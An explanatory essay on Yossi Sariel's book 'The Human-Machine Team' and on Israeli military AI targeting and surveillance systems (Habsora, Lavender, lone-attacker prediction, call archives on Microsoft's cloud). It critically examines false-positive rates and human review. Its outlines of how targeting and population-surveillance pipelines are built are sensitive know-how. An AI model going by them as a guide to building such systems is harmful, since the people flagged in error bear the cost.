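# Yossi Sariel's "The Human-Machine Team" and Unit 8200's use of AI

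## The author, the book and how he was identified

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, intercepts calls, messages and other electronic signals, breaks codes and analyses what it collects. Yossi Sariel, a career intelligence officer, took command of it in February 2021 and announced his resignation in September 2024. In 2021 he also published a short book in English, *The Human-Machine Team*, signed only "Brigadier General Y.S." He argues that analysts and machine-learning systems (software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to fill in what is missing) can do together what neither can do alone, and that the first countries to combine them will win wars by doing so.

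The Guardian named Sariel as the author in April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, when journalists had begun to describe Israeli systems that recommended people and buildings as targets. Officers of his rank rarely explain in public, before a war, how they think such systems should work. Readers can use the book to compare his plan with what is known about how the systems have been used.

Sariel grew up in Haifa, enlisted in 1997 and began as an intelligence and cyber officer in Unit 8200. He later served as intelligence officer of Division 91, which faces Lebanon, as head of the northern arena in Military Intelligence's research division, and as intelligence officer of Central Command, whose area includes the West Bank. The book draws on that experience. Its main scenario is a war in Lebanon, and one of its three case studies concerns lone attackers with knives and cars.

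Sariel wrote the book during a study year at the National Defense University in Washington, where he was one of 70 foreign students from 54 countries. It grew out of his first aim for the year, which was to improve his English, and for which he bought a laptop without Hebrew letters. One of his advisers, James Keagle, suggested the title and the idea of organising the book around teams. Others had already written about the idea. Sariel credits a 2016 White House report and two business books from 2018, Thomas Malone's *Superminds* and Paul Daugherty and James Wilson's *Human + Machine*, and his reading list includes a British Ministry of Defence paper called "Human-Machine Teaming". He added the view from inside an intelligence service. The latest dated items on the reading list are from February 2019, so the AI he has in mind is mostly face recognition, automatic transcription and programs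 that play chess and Go.

### The argument

Y.S. opens with what he calls an elevator speech. He argues that a machine can generate information from large data sets better than people can, but that it does not understand context, has no feelings or ethics, and cannot think unconventionally. He concludes that it is a mistake to rank either above the other, and that people and machines should learn together to produce what he calls "super-cognition".

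His notion of prediction comes from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who define it as using available information to produce missing information. A prediction in this sense can be about the present, such as where a rocket launcher is hidden today. Y.S. describes this idea as an "aha!" moment. It explains why he thinks machine learning suits intelligence work so well, since much of what an intelligence service wants to know is already a fact, and its files may already contain traces of it.

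The preface uses the example of Robert Bowers, who killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh on 27 October 2018. He was on no watch list, but he had a licence to carry firearms, had blamed Jews for helping migrants, and had posted a threat online about an hour before the attack. Y.S. imagines a series of alarms: one when an unfamiliar phone appears in the compound, one when a camera with facial recognition identifies Bowers in the car park, and one in response to his last post. He writes that analysts could not have connected those traces by themselves, however many there were, and that a machine could not have decided by itself to investigate Bowers. He does not ask there how many other licence-holders with ugly posts would have set off the same alarms, which one would need to know to tell whether the scheme would work.

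The book's clearest example of how people and software would learn from each other is a passage on analysts' questions. An analyst might search for people who are usually asleep at eleven at night but who, in the past month, were awake between one and four in the morning. The question and the answer can both become "features", the measurable traits from which a machine-learning system builds its model. Y.S. estimates that intelligence organisations ask hundreds of thousands of such questions a month. Each one records somebody's hunch about what matters. The system trains on these hunches, and the analysts get better lists to ask about next.

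In the same chapter, Y.S. takes Google as his model for how an analyst should treat an archive. When a search turns up nothing on the first page, he assumes that he asked badly, not that Google lacks the answer. He wants intelligence officers to think the same way because, he argues, with near-infinite data almost every question has a possible answer somewhere in the files. But an archive can lack the answer or hold a wrong one, and an analyst who has learned to blame his own question will be slow to notice either.

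Sariel also offers little proof in the theoretical chapters that a human-machine team does better than either member alone. He imagines Garry Kasparov teaming up with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess, and asserts, without citing any games, that the pair would never again have lost to a person, a computer or another such pair.

Y.S. illustrates the partnership between human and machine with *havruta*, the Jewish practice of reading a text with a partner and arguing over it. The word is Aramaic for companionship. He retells a story from the Talmud about Rabbi Yohanan, who headed a religious academy, and Reish Lakish, who in this telling was "head of the mafia". The rabbi saw Reish Lakish hauling logs across a river and told him that such strength belonged to the study of Torah. They agreed that Reish Lakish would study and marry the rabbi's sister, and the two men became constant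 partners. When Reish Lakish died, the academy's cleverest student took his place, and after a while Rabbi Yohanan announced that he wanted to die. The student gave 24 reasons why each new idea was right, whereas Reish Lakish had always given 24 reasons why it was wrong, which had forced the two of them to think of something better.

In the story, a good partner disagrees, and one who only confirms adds nothing, however clever he is. An analyst who approves whatever the software proposes is like the student in the story, and software that returns more of what its users already suspected is no better. Y.S. plainly believes this about people. He writes in his acknowledgements that the most important ideas came out of disagreement, and he thanks his English teacher, Seth Riebman, as his own havruta. He is vaguer about machines. He writes of "bouncing" data and ideas back and forth, but in his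 case studies the software mostly proposes and people check, and he never describes software that objects to a human idea. Argument also takes time, and elsewhere he complains that people are a "bottleneck", too slow at both finding and approving targets. He does not explain how a partner with 24 objections would fit into a process that he wants to speed up.

Sariel writes about the next five to ten years and declines to guess at the state of AI in 2040. He does not take up general AI, meaning a machine that could match a person across the full range of mental tasks. He disagrees both with people who expect machines to replace humanity and with those who think AI is just more mathematics. He notes that people invented Go, even though computers can now beat its champions. He can imagine software that lays out options in a choice between peace and war, but people would make the choice. He writes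 that the selection of targets would rest on "mutual decisions" and not on machine decisions.

Calling the decision "mutual" leaves it unclear who is at fault if an officer approves a house that software proposed and the house turns out to hold only a family. Y.S. sees at least part of this problem. He ends his chapter on obstacles by asking whether armies will take human lives on the basis of AI, and whether they will attack a place with people in it just because machine learning picked the time and the spot. His closing chapter, on leadership, covers strategy, sharing information, promoting women (he wants them in 51 per cent of senior posts) and loosening hierarchy, but does not return to these questions.

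Sariel focuses on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which he calls the largest threat to Israel's national security. It fired more than 4,000 rockets in 33 days during the 2006 war. By the time he was writing, it had over 100,000, with launchers hidden in towns and villages, where they were hard to find and harder to hit without killing civilians. In his scenario for 2035, Hezbollah has more than 200,000 rockets, over 1,000 drones with AI, and an ageing leader who wants a historic victory. His main answer is a "targets machine", a system that would propose thousands of new targets. He mentions Gaza only briefly, as a place of attack tunnels and inconclusive operations, though according to a note, the ideas could apply to other enemies "with updates".

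### FAST

The plan for getting there is FAST, which stands for Foundations, Acceleration and Singularity Time. For the foundations, which Y.S. compares to sewer pipes, an organisation has to collect as much data of as many kinds as it can, store and label it with cloud technology, join secret and public data on one network, and buy enough computing power. If it can pay for only one thing, he writes, it should be the structure that holds its information.

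Acceleration means choosing a few jobs that AI can already improve and pushing them hard, preferably through small new units that do nothing else. His candidates include cyber operations, border security and the production of targets. He also lists the transcription, translation and image analysis that occupy thousands of people in every intelligence service, and he expected that machines could take over more than 80 per cent of that work within five years. Singularity Time means keeping some people at work on ideas that look wholly unrealistic today, in the hope that a few of them will help sooner than anyone expects. The name recalls the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* was one of the reasons Y.S. took up the subject.

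Sariel is not quite consistent about the order of the work. He warns that an army will fail if it builds AI systems on disordered data, but will wait for decades if it tries to put its data in order first, because more data keep arriving. So he wants every floor of the building to go up at once, but two chapters later he insists that nobody can start on the upper floors until the foundation is finished.

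Much of the rest is advice on changing a secretive bureaucracy, and most of the book's material on fighting is in one of its nine chapters. Y.S. wants intelligence units to give up their monopoly on data and let the rest of the military use it. He wants security organisations to get 80 per cent of their digital products from outside, up from a typical figure of about 20 per cent, and to find a safe way of putting classified material in the cloud. For managers he recommends "4 x 4", a weekly review of goals for the next four days, four weeks, four months and four years, which he says he has used in his own work.

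### How the author became known

The author gave only his initials, Y.S., but the book contains details that could help identify him. He thanks Nadav Zafrir, a former commander of Unit 8200, for helping to reorganise the manuscript. He names his university, his advisers and a fellow Israeli student, and gives the first names of his wife and children. His reading list includes a file path from his computer that contains his first name. Nobody seems to have checked the final text carefully, since the notes still contain an editor's queries, including one in which the editor asks where a promised section is.

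The link to Unit 8200 was in print by April 2022. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, David Siman-Tov (2022), a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, set out the views of "the commander of Unit 8200", whom he did not name. According to this commander, a machine can create information from big data better than people can, but it does not understand context, has no emotions or ethics and cannot think outside the box, so there is no sense in prioritising one over the other. The book's elevator speech contains the same points in nearly the same words. Siman-Tov may have taken them from a talk rather than the book; he moved in the same circles as Y.S., who cites an article that Siman-Tov co-wrote in 2018. Either way, a reader who compared the two texts could have worked out, two years before the newspapers did, which post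 Y.S. held.

Sariel's name became public on 5 April 2024. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Guardian's report, said the book on Amazon had left a digital trail to a private Google account in Sariel's name, with a unique ID and links to maps in the account. The trail most likely began with the email address for readers on the book's copyright page. The Guardian had also confirmed the authorship with several sources, according to Israel National News.

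Most of the coverage focused on the blunder. The New Republic, in *Israeli Spy Chief Accidentally Blows Cover with Amazon Self-Publishing*, wrote that a national security professional should have known better. Its writer also called Sariel the mastermind behind the military's AI strategy, but the book can't establish that, because Y.S. describes what armies should build and says little about what he had built himself. Israel National News called his vision radical and misdated the book by twenty years. When Sariel resigned that September over his unit's part in the failure to warn of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, both Israel Hayom, in *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), and The Jerusalem Post, in *Unit 8200 commander resigns*, mentioned the exposure again.

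Academic notice came later, when George Ellison (2026) reviewed the book in *Book Review The Human–Machine Team*, five years after it appeared and two years after the Guardian named its author. The library record of the review still lists the book's author as Brigadier General Y. S.

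## The "targets machine" and target production in Gaza and Lebanon

Sariel's first case study describes a shortage of targets, caused by analysts finding Hezbollah's hidden launchers too slowly. He asks the reader to imagine an army that has 80,000 targets before a war and adds 1,500 new ones every day during it. He writes that compiling the prewar list by hand would take thousands of investigators years. Within weeks or months of finding a target, they would no longer know whether it was still relevant, and many targets would change as soon as the war began.

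Sariel wants "targets in context", meaning that each comes with a current judgement on whether fighters are at the site and whether the air force could hit it without harming civilians. He reasons that an enemy that is worse off every day than the day before will want to end the war as soon as it can. But armies have usually found most of their targets before the fighting starts, and it takes a special effort to find and hit a new one in time. He argues that a daily supply of new targets would keep up the pressure.

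Sariel argues that a "human bottleneck" holds up finding and approving targets, and that no number of extra staff could clear it in wartime. He gives no figures to support this.

### From data to a suggested target

The targets machine starts with data about the battlefield and the population: images, phone records, contacts and social media connections. This data is stored so that software can link one kind to another.

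The next step is to build the model, the rule that turns traits into a prediction. It can use a few strong features from secret sources, which link a piece of information to a location, or hundreds or thousands of weak ones. Sariel's examples of weak features are sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. Any of these could be true of a member's cousin or a student, but he expects many of them together to support a prediction. He would combine both kinds of feature and build the model from a "control group" of targets that the army already knows to be real.

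In training, engineers run the model over the data repeatedly and correct it, for instance if it relies too much on patterns in pictures. In evaluation, they test it on data they kept out of training. The next step is "hyperparameter tuning", which Sariel describes as giving more weight to the features that did well. Engineers normally use the term for choosing settings before training, such as how complex the model may become. In the last step, prediction, the software takes in secret and public data and suggests new places where launchers may be hidden.

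The control group is a weak point in this plan because it contains only targets that older methods caught. The software therefore learns to find more of the same kind and may miss a launcher hidden in a new way. Sariel does not mention a second group of places known to be harmless, which engineers would need to measure how often the software flags a harmless house. He admits that each war is unique and that enemies will try to confuse the software. He proposes building the model on data for the new war rather than on the character of earlier ones, but the data also change when a war starts, because people flee their homes and swap phones.

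### What a 70 per cent match leaves out

"Usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough," Sariel writes of the evaluation. He does not say what the percentage measures. It could be the share of real launch sites that the software finds, or the share of all its verdicts that are right. An officer could not tell from either figure how many of the flagged places were flagged wrongly.

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 buildings, 1,000 hide a launcher, and software correctly classifies 80 per cent of the buildings with launchers and 80 per cent of those without. It flags 800 of the 1,000 launch sites, but also 19,800 of the 99,000 ordinary buildings, so fewer than 4 per cent of the 20,600 flagged buildings hide a launcher. For 90 per cent of flags to be right, with the same 800 sites found, the software could wrongly flag only about 89 ordinary buildings, an error rate below 0.1 per cent.

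So the share of wrong flags depends on how rare launchers are as well as how good the software is. Strong features from secret sources might greatly reduce the errors, but nobody could tell from a score of 80 per cent whether they had.

Someone therefore has to catch the mistaken flags. For this, Sariel relies on his "mutual decisions", and says only that the team of people and software "helps monitor ethical issues". He does not say what a reviewer would examine or for how long.

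The number of reviewers needed depends on how long each target takes to check. Suppose 1,500 suggestions arrive in a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in about 8.3 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 250 hours, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take nearly 190 people. An army can keep up by assigning more reviewers or by checking less carefully, which requires fewer people. But a country at war could plausibly assign 190 officers, so Sariel's claim that extra staff would not help is much weaker for approving targets than for finding them. RUSI, a London defence think tank, expected that commanders would want several people to cross-check each target, and that this would cancel some of the speed gained.

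### Faster production in Gaza

The Israeli military had begun to organise itself this way before the book came out. In 2019 it created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's machine produced 100 new targets a day in the Gaza war of May 2021, whereas in the past the army had sometimes produced 50 in a year. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, includes his remarks.

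The investigation centred on Habsora (the Gospel), a system that recommends buildings and other sites as targets. On 2 November 2023 the military said that Habsora allowed it to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Intelligence sources told the magazine that its recommendations included the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A former officer said that a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. A source who had worked in the targets division said, "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

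The totals that +972 Magazine collected, mostly of targets struck, give a rough idea of the change. The daily averages are simple division.

| Campaign in Gaza | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | first 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

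The air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021, according to the magazine's sources. In 2023 it kept going, and by mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, including over 3,500 since a truce collapsed on 1 December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

Software does not explain the whole increase in targets. The military classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category of tower blocks and public buildings. Sources said the army bombed these mainly to put pressure on civilians. The army could find tower blocks without machine learning. It had also widened its rules so that the home of any Hamas fighter, however junior, could be a target, which would have produced more targets even with the old methods.

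### Scoring people

Lavender applies a similar method to people. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said the system learned the features of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, looked for those features in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

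About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to act on the lists without examining the raw intelligence. If that accuracy held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list. The book leaves out this kind of figure, the share of flags that are correct.

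The true error rate may well have been higher, mainly because of what counted as correct. With 300 names in the sample, random sampling error would be only about three or four percentage points. But a source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and trained the system on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification.

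A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that when targets ran short his unit lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores. At times the definition of an operative was so broad that the system "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one, where the evidence against each person is weaker.

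The system also sometimes mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a fighter's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Sariel's model would treat changing phones often as a sign of Hezbollah membership, but one source said Palestinians in Gaza "change phones all the time" during a war.

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. That check could not catch a man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in 16 days. This suggests that the shorter check saved little labour, given that each decision was whether to kill someone, though even ten minutes might be too short to establish that a man was a fighter.

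Some officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in a war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept some mistakes. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgment, but a statistical mechanism also carries out whatever policy its users give it. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. On several occasions, it approved more than 100 for a senior commander. B. remembered the limit for junior targets falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again.

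Practice in Gaza differed most from the book in its use of location. Sariel wanted to know who was at a site so that the air force could strike when civilians were safe. The officers said that in Gaza, tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, and that the air force bombed him there, usually at night, because home was the easiest place to find him.

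The testimony is inconsistent on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. Others said that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists only after two weeks, and that the lists grew later still. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had also shared the accounts with the Guardian, whose report therefore relied on the same witnesses.

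### What the military says about human approval

The military denied most of this, and The Guardian published its full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. According to the military, commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and may not go ahead if the harm would be excessive. The military added that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected outright the claim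 that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer official account in June 2024 and updated it on 19 October 2026. According to this account, Habsora suggests certain physical objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst must examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target and that both reduce the risk of error.

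Some of these statements are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The military's spokesman had described automatic tools that "produce targets", and Kochavi had described a machine that turned data into targets. The denial about predicting who is a militant also conflicts with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained the footage and slides, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different system from Lavender, but the military's denial covered any such system.

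Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, found the officers' and the military's accounts of target approval at least partially consistent, and identified the main issue as what happens after the software's initial analysis. Both accounts include a human check before a strike, but the officers describe how it was done on a busy day, while the military describes what its rules require. These descriptions could both be true if officers broke the rules or if commanders let a very short check count as an independent examination.

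The military could settle much of the argument by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, since a reviewer who never rejects anything adds very little. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly noted that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems, but judged from the available evidence that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that Israeli forces who use them risk breaking the rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians.

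### Lebanon

The war Sariel had planned for began in September 2024 with sabotage. Hezbollah's pagers exploded, followed a day later by hundreds of its walkie-talkies. The second day's explosions killed at least 25 people and injured 750, according to the London Review of Books. On 23 September the Israeli military said it had struck about 1,600 targets in Lebanon, and the Lebanese health ministry counted more than 500 dead.

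The military's count of strikes in Lebanon on a single day is very close to the book's 1,500 targets a day, but Sariel was writing about targets newly discovered each day. Israel had been collecting targets in Lebanon since the 2006 war, so the opening attack seems more comparable to his stockpile of 80,000 targets than to his daily supply. The IDF account of Habsora and Lavender discusses their use in Gaza but does not mention Lebanon, so it is unclear how much either contributed there.

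The pace rose again in 2026. In March, during a war against Iran and Hezbollah, Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* reported strikes on more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or about 1,000 a day, and said that target production had "expanded dramatically". It gave no separate figure for Lebanon. It also described Loham, a planning system that matches the list of targets with the available aircraft, munitions and fuel. Loham addresses a gap Sariel had complained of, between what he called the "intelligence factory" and the "fire factory". Ynet mentioned criticism within the military that it might be relying too much on such systems, and the military again answered that a human always makes the final decision.

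### Influence or resemblance

The dates make it doubtful that all this was the book put into practice, since the targets division was already two years old when the book appeared. The larger programme was also not Sariel's alone. Momentum, a multi-year plan for the whole military, included using AI to enlarge the military's stock of targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer*. Loham came from Matzpen, a software unit outside Military Intelligence.

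Col. Yoav's lecture is the best evidence of a direct connection, because he worked under Sariel and described much the same design. But he said the army first used the system in May 2021, three months after Sariel took command of Unit 8200, so engineers had probably started on it before Sariel arrived. Sariel may well have pushed the work forward after that, and Siman-Tov wrote in 2022 that the unit was leading the military's transformation. The book could be as much a description of projects already under way as a plan for new ones.

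The machine described in "The Human-Machine Team" resembles both Habsora and Lavender but matches neither exactly. It suggests places, as Habsora does, but finds them using information about people's phones and contacts, which is closer to Lavender. +972 Magazine called the machine "similar in description" to Lavender and wrote that in the book, humans make the decision to attack. Sariel's phrase is "mutual decisions", which is a weaker assurance of human control.

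## Predicting lone attackers and storing a population's communications

Sariel's second case study is about predicting who will attack. In the autumn of 2015 Palestinians, many of them teenagers, began stabbing Israelis with kitchen knives and running them over with family cars. Sariel, then the intelligence officer of Central Command, remembers going "from funeral to funeral". An intelligence service usually learns of an attack in advance by recruiting someone in the group behind it or by eavesdropping on its members. Most of these attackers belonged to no group, and Sariel writes that some did not know a day earlier that they would attack.

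Sariel describes a four-step method. First, people set the limits of the problem and list what past attackers had in common. People and software then turn these traits into a profile of a potential attacker. The software searches the data for people who fit the profile and lists them as suspects. Finally, people check the suspects and decide what to do about them. Sariel says that checking everybody by hand would take more than 20,000 analysts and 20 million years. He can't have meant this literally, since each of 20,000 analysts would have only about 150 West Bank residents to check.

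The case study is about a page long. Sariel ends it by claiming that the method has helped "to prevent tens of lone-wolf terror attacks every month", but he gives no source or examples.

### What the Israeli press found

Reports from the time confirm that such a system existed. According to The Jewish Press (2016), the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, worked with Military Intelligence and Central Command on an algorithm that picked out key words, mostly in Facebook posts. Haaretz's 2017 investigation, *The Facebook arrests*, drew on a recording of a July 2016 briefing at which an officer explained the method. Intelligence staff had studied the early attackers and built three or four profiles from their age, home, state of mind and relatives' records. Most of these attackers were under 25, and about 40 per cent were going through personal hardship and seemed to want to die as martyrs.

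The Israeli commentator Ehud Yaari wrote in *How Israel Catches Lone Wolves* (2017) that about half of the lone attackers came from six places and about half of the attempts took place around the same six road junctions. Many attackers had posted a new photograph of themselves on Facebook in the weeks or days before, so that mourners would have a flattering one.

In March 2016 the system flagged a 17-year-old girl who was having trouble with her parents and may have been depressed. Police stopped her taxi on the way to one of those junctions and found a knife. An official told AFP that she was suicidal and possibly wanted soldiers to kill her, according to Capital FM's *Israeli experience shows challenge in stopping lone wolf attacks* (2016).

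Beyond single cases, the evidence consists of totals from Israeli officials, and they count different things. Yaari counted roughly 400 thwarted assaults in a little over a year, or about 25 to 35 a month, which fits Sariel's "tens". Harel (2017), in *Israeli Monitoring of Social Media Thwarts Terror Attacks by 2,200 Palestinians*, reported that 2,200 people were stopped "at various stages" of planning in less than a year. Israel arrested more than 400 of them, the Palestinian Authority arrested a similar number, and the rest received warnings. In 2018 a minister, Gilad Erdan, spoke of just over 200 foiled attacks, according to Inquirer's *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018).

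Most of the 2,200 would probably never have hurt anyone. Palestinians attempted about 80 attacks in October 2015, the worst month, and a whole year at that rate would come to 960.

Attacks fell steeply, from about 60 serious ones in October 2015 to four or five a month by the following spring, by Yaari's count. Yisrael Katz, then the intelligence minister, told Haaretz that the decline proved the right people had been arrested: "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks." But Israel took other measures during the same period. Yaari thought the most important was arguably its effort to calm the dispute over the Temple Mount, the Jerusalem site that Muslims call Haram al-Sharif. Israel also revoked work permits held by attackers' relatives and raided weapons workshops, while the Palestinian Authority's share of arrests rose from a tenth to a third. Attacks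 would probably have declined somewhat anyway, because the comparison starts from the worst month.

Arrests also make the predictions hard to test, because nobody can know what a person in custody would have done. The security services could partly test them by tracking how many people the software flagged but officers left alone went on to attack, and publishing the figure. They do not appear to have done so.

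### One right flag in 376

Lone attackers are much rarer than hidden rocket launchers, so wrong flags are a bigger problem in predicting them than for the targets machine. In an invented example, 100 people in a population of 3,000,000 will attack someone in the coming year, and a system flags 80 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everybody else. It correctly flags 80 people and wrongly flags about 30,000, so about one flag in 376 is right. For half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 37,500.

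A trait can be common among attackers and still be a poor predictor of who will attack. The Embassy of Israel's *Israel anti terror method* reported that 60 per cent of lone attackers had signalled their intent on social media. A Shin Bet official told a military court that 70 per cent of attackers with accounts had posted "extreme and irregular" expressions. Neither figure shows how many people who never attacked anyone had posted similar things, which a court would need to know to judge a post's value as evidence.

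Defenders of the method answer that a flag only starts an inquiry. "You still need an analyst," the officer said at the 2016 briefing. He described almost daily meetings where staff decided whether to watch a person, talk to the parents or make an arrest. This answer is good but incomplete. A visit to the parents harms an innocent family far less than a prison term does, and it might help a suicidal teenager. The reported total of 2,200 also suggests that the real software made far fewer mistakes than the hypothetical system, or that analysts rejected most of its suggestions.

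Still, the analysts' checks have to be extremely accurate. If analysts in the invented example cleared 99 per cent of the harmless people and kept all 80 attackers, about 300 harmless people would remain on the list, nearly four-fifths of the total. Guy Caspi, whose company sold prediction software to security agencies, told Haaretz that intelligence organisations say, "I don't care about 2 or 3 percent of false positives." If he meant the share of harmless people flagged, a 2 per cent rate would flag 60,000 out of 3,000,000.

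In the West Bank, officers could also detain people on suspicion quite easily. Israeli forces arrested Su'ad Zariqat, a 29-year-old widow from near Hebron, in December 2015. She says they showed her a Facebook post with a picture of her husband, who had died in an accident in Israel five years earlier, and the words "May God unite us in heaven." She had used a word related to *shahid*, or martyr, which Palestinians also use for people who die in car crashes. The army held her without trial under a four-month order, which it then extended by four months. Haaretz did not establish that software had picked her out, but she fitted the profile closely.

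Maurice Hirsch, a former chief military prosecutor in the West Bank, said that prosecutors had to try bringing criminal charges before resorting to detention without trial. So when they suspected that someone might carry out an attack and had enough evidence of incitement, they charged the person with incitement. A forecast of violence could therefore lead to a conviction for a Facebook post, without prosecutors having to show that the forecast was right.

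Erdan's office said the authorities quickly release people they have wrongly identified, but gave no figures. Erdan said more than 200 suspects had confessed to planning attacks. Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, replied that anyone can be pressured into confessing and that the military courts convict nearly everyone.

### Why the method needs data on everyone

Many of the attackers were unknown to the security services, so files on known suspects would not have included them. Engineers also cannot tell whether a trait distinguishes attackers unless they know how common it is among other people. An intelligence service therefore has two reasons to collect data on the whole population.

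Sariel welcomes this and aims to know "everything about everyone". He wants analysts to be able to ask, for example, who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. Answering the last part alone requires a record of where everybody slept. He adds that if a fifth of the data is cut off from the rest, all of it may be worthless.

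Sariel thinks most of the information a security service needs each day is public, but that it makes little sense without the secret part. He proposes a "closed-open-closed" network as part of the foundations in his FAST plan. The network is closed to outsiders to protect secrets, opens to bring in material from the internet, and closes again once the two kinds of information have been merged. An officer could take a picture with a private phone, send it to the classified system and have it matched against secret files.

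Sariel writes that only companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have clouds big enough to store all this, and he calls the CIA's decision to use Amazon's "just the first step". He also wants to buy 80 per cent of digital products from outside. Air forces used to have better aircraft than anyone else, he argues, but in digital technology private companies will always have more money, data, experience and staff. He asks how a security service could use Amazon's cloud and "feel secure", but he seems to be thinking of leaks and does not consider that the company might object to what the service stores there.

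### Millions of phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Sariel had started on this programme well before the book. After the 2015 attacks, he oversaw a large increase in the volume of Palestinian communications that Unit 8200 intercepted and kept, according to The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, published in August 2025. An officer who worked for him described the idea as "tracking everyone, all the time". One system from this period, "noisy message", gave every text message between Palestinians in the West Bank a risk rating based on suspicious words. It could identify people who discussed weapons or wanting to die.

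Phone calls take up far more storage space than texts. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of the same joint investigation with Local Call, reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 Sariel went to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle to ask for more storage. He told the company he wanted to move as much as 70 per cent of the unit's data, including top secret material, into a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

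According to internal records that the Guardian saw, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested at that meeting that the unit start with certain workloads and "then gradually move towards the 70% mark". Microsoft said that he attended only the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. Both accounts could be true, since ten minutes is long enough to endorse a plan, and in the records Sariel speaks only of "sensitive workloads".

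Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data Unit 8200 kept in its cloud. But the leaked documents suggest that the company's engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one source said. Some of Microsoft's employees in Israel had served in Unit 8200.

The system began operating in 2022, and officers described it as "a million calls an hour". That would be 24 million calls a day, or nearly five for every Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza, so the phrase may describe a goal or a busy hour rather than an average. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough to hold about 200 million hours of audio. Some of this data may have belonged to other units, and some may not have been recordings.

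The unit typically kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to. Previously it had to choose whom to record. With the archive, an officer could listen to the past calls of someone who had only just attracted attention, which is its main appeal for anyone trying to stop lone attackers. Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives. One said it was reassuring that the system would pick up a person saying, "I want to become a martyr."

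Other sources described uses that had little to do with preventing attacks. Some in the unit said that colleagues had used the archive to blackmail people or to justify a killing after the fact. An officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, "that's where they find the excuse". The same officer said that almost nobody in the occupied territories was now "clean". The archive that might reveal an attacker also lets an officer choose a person first and look for the grounds afterwards, if it holds enough recordings of them.

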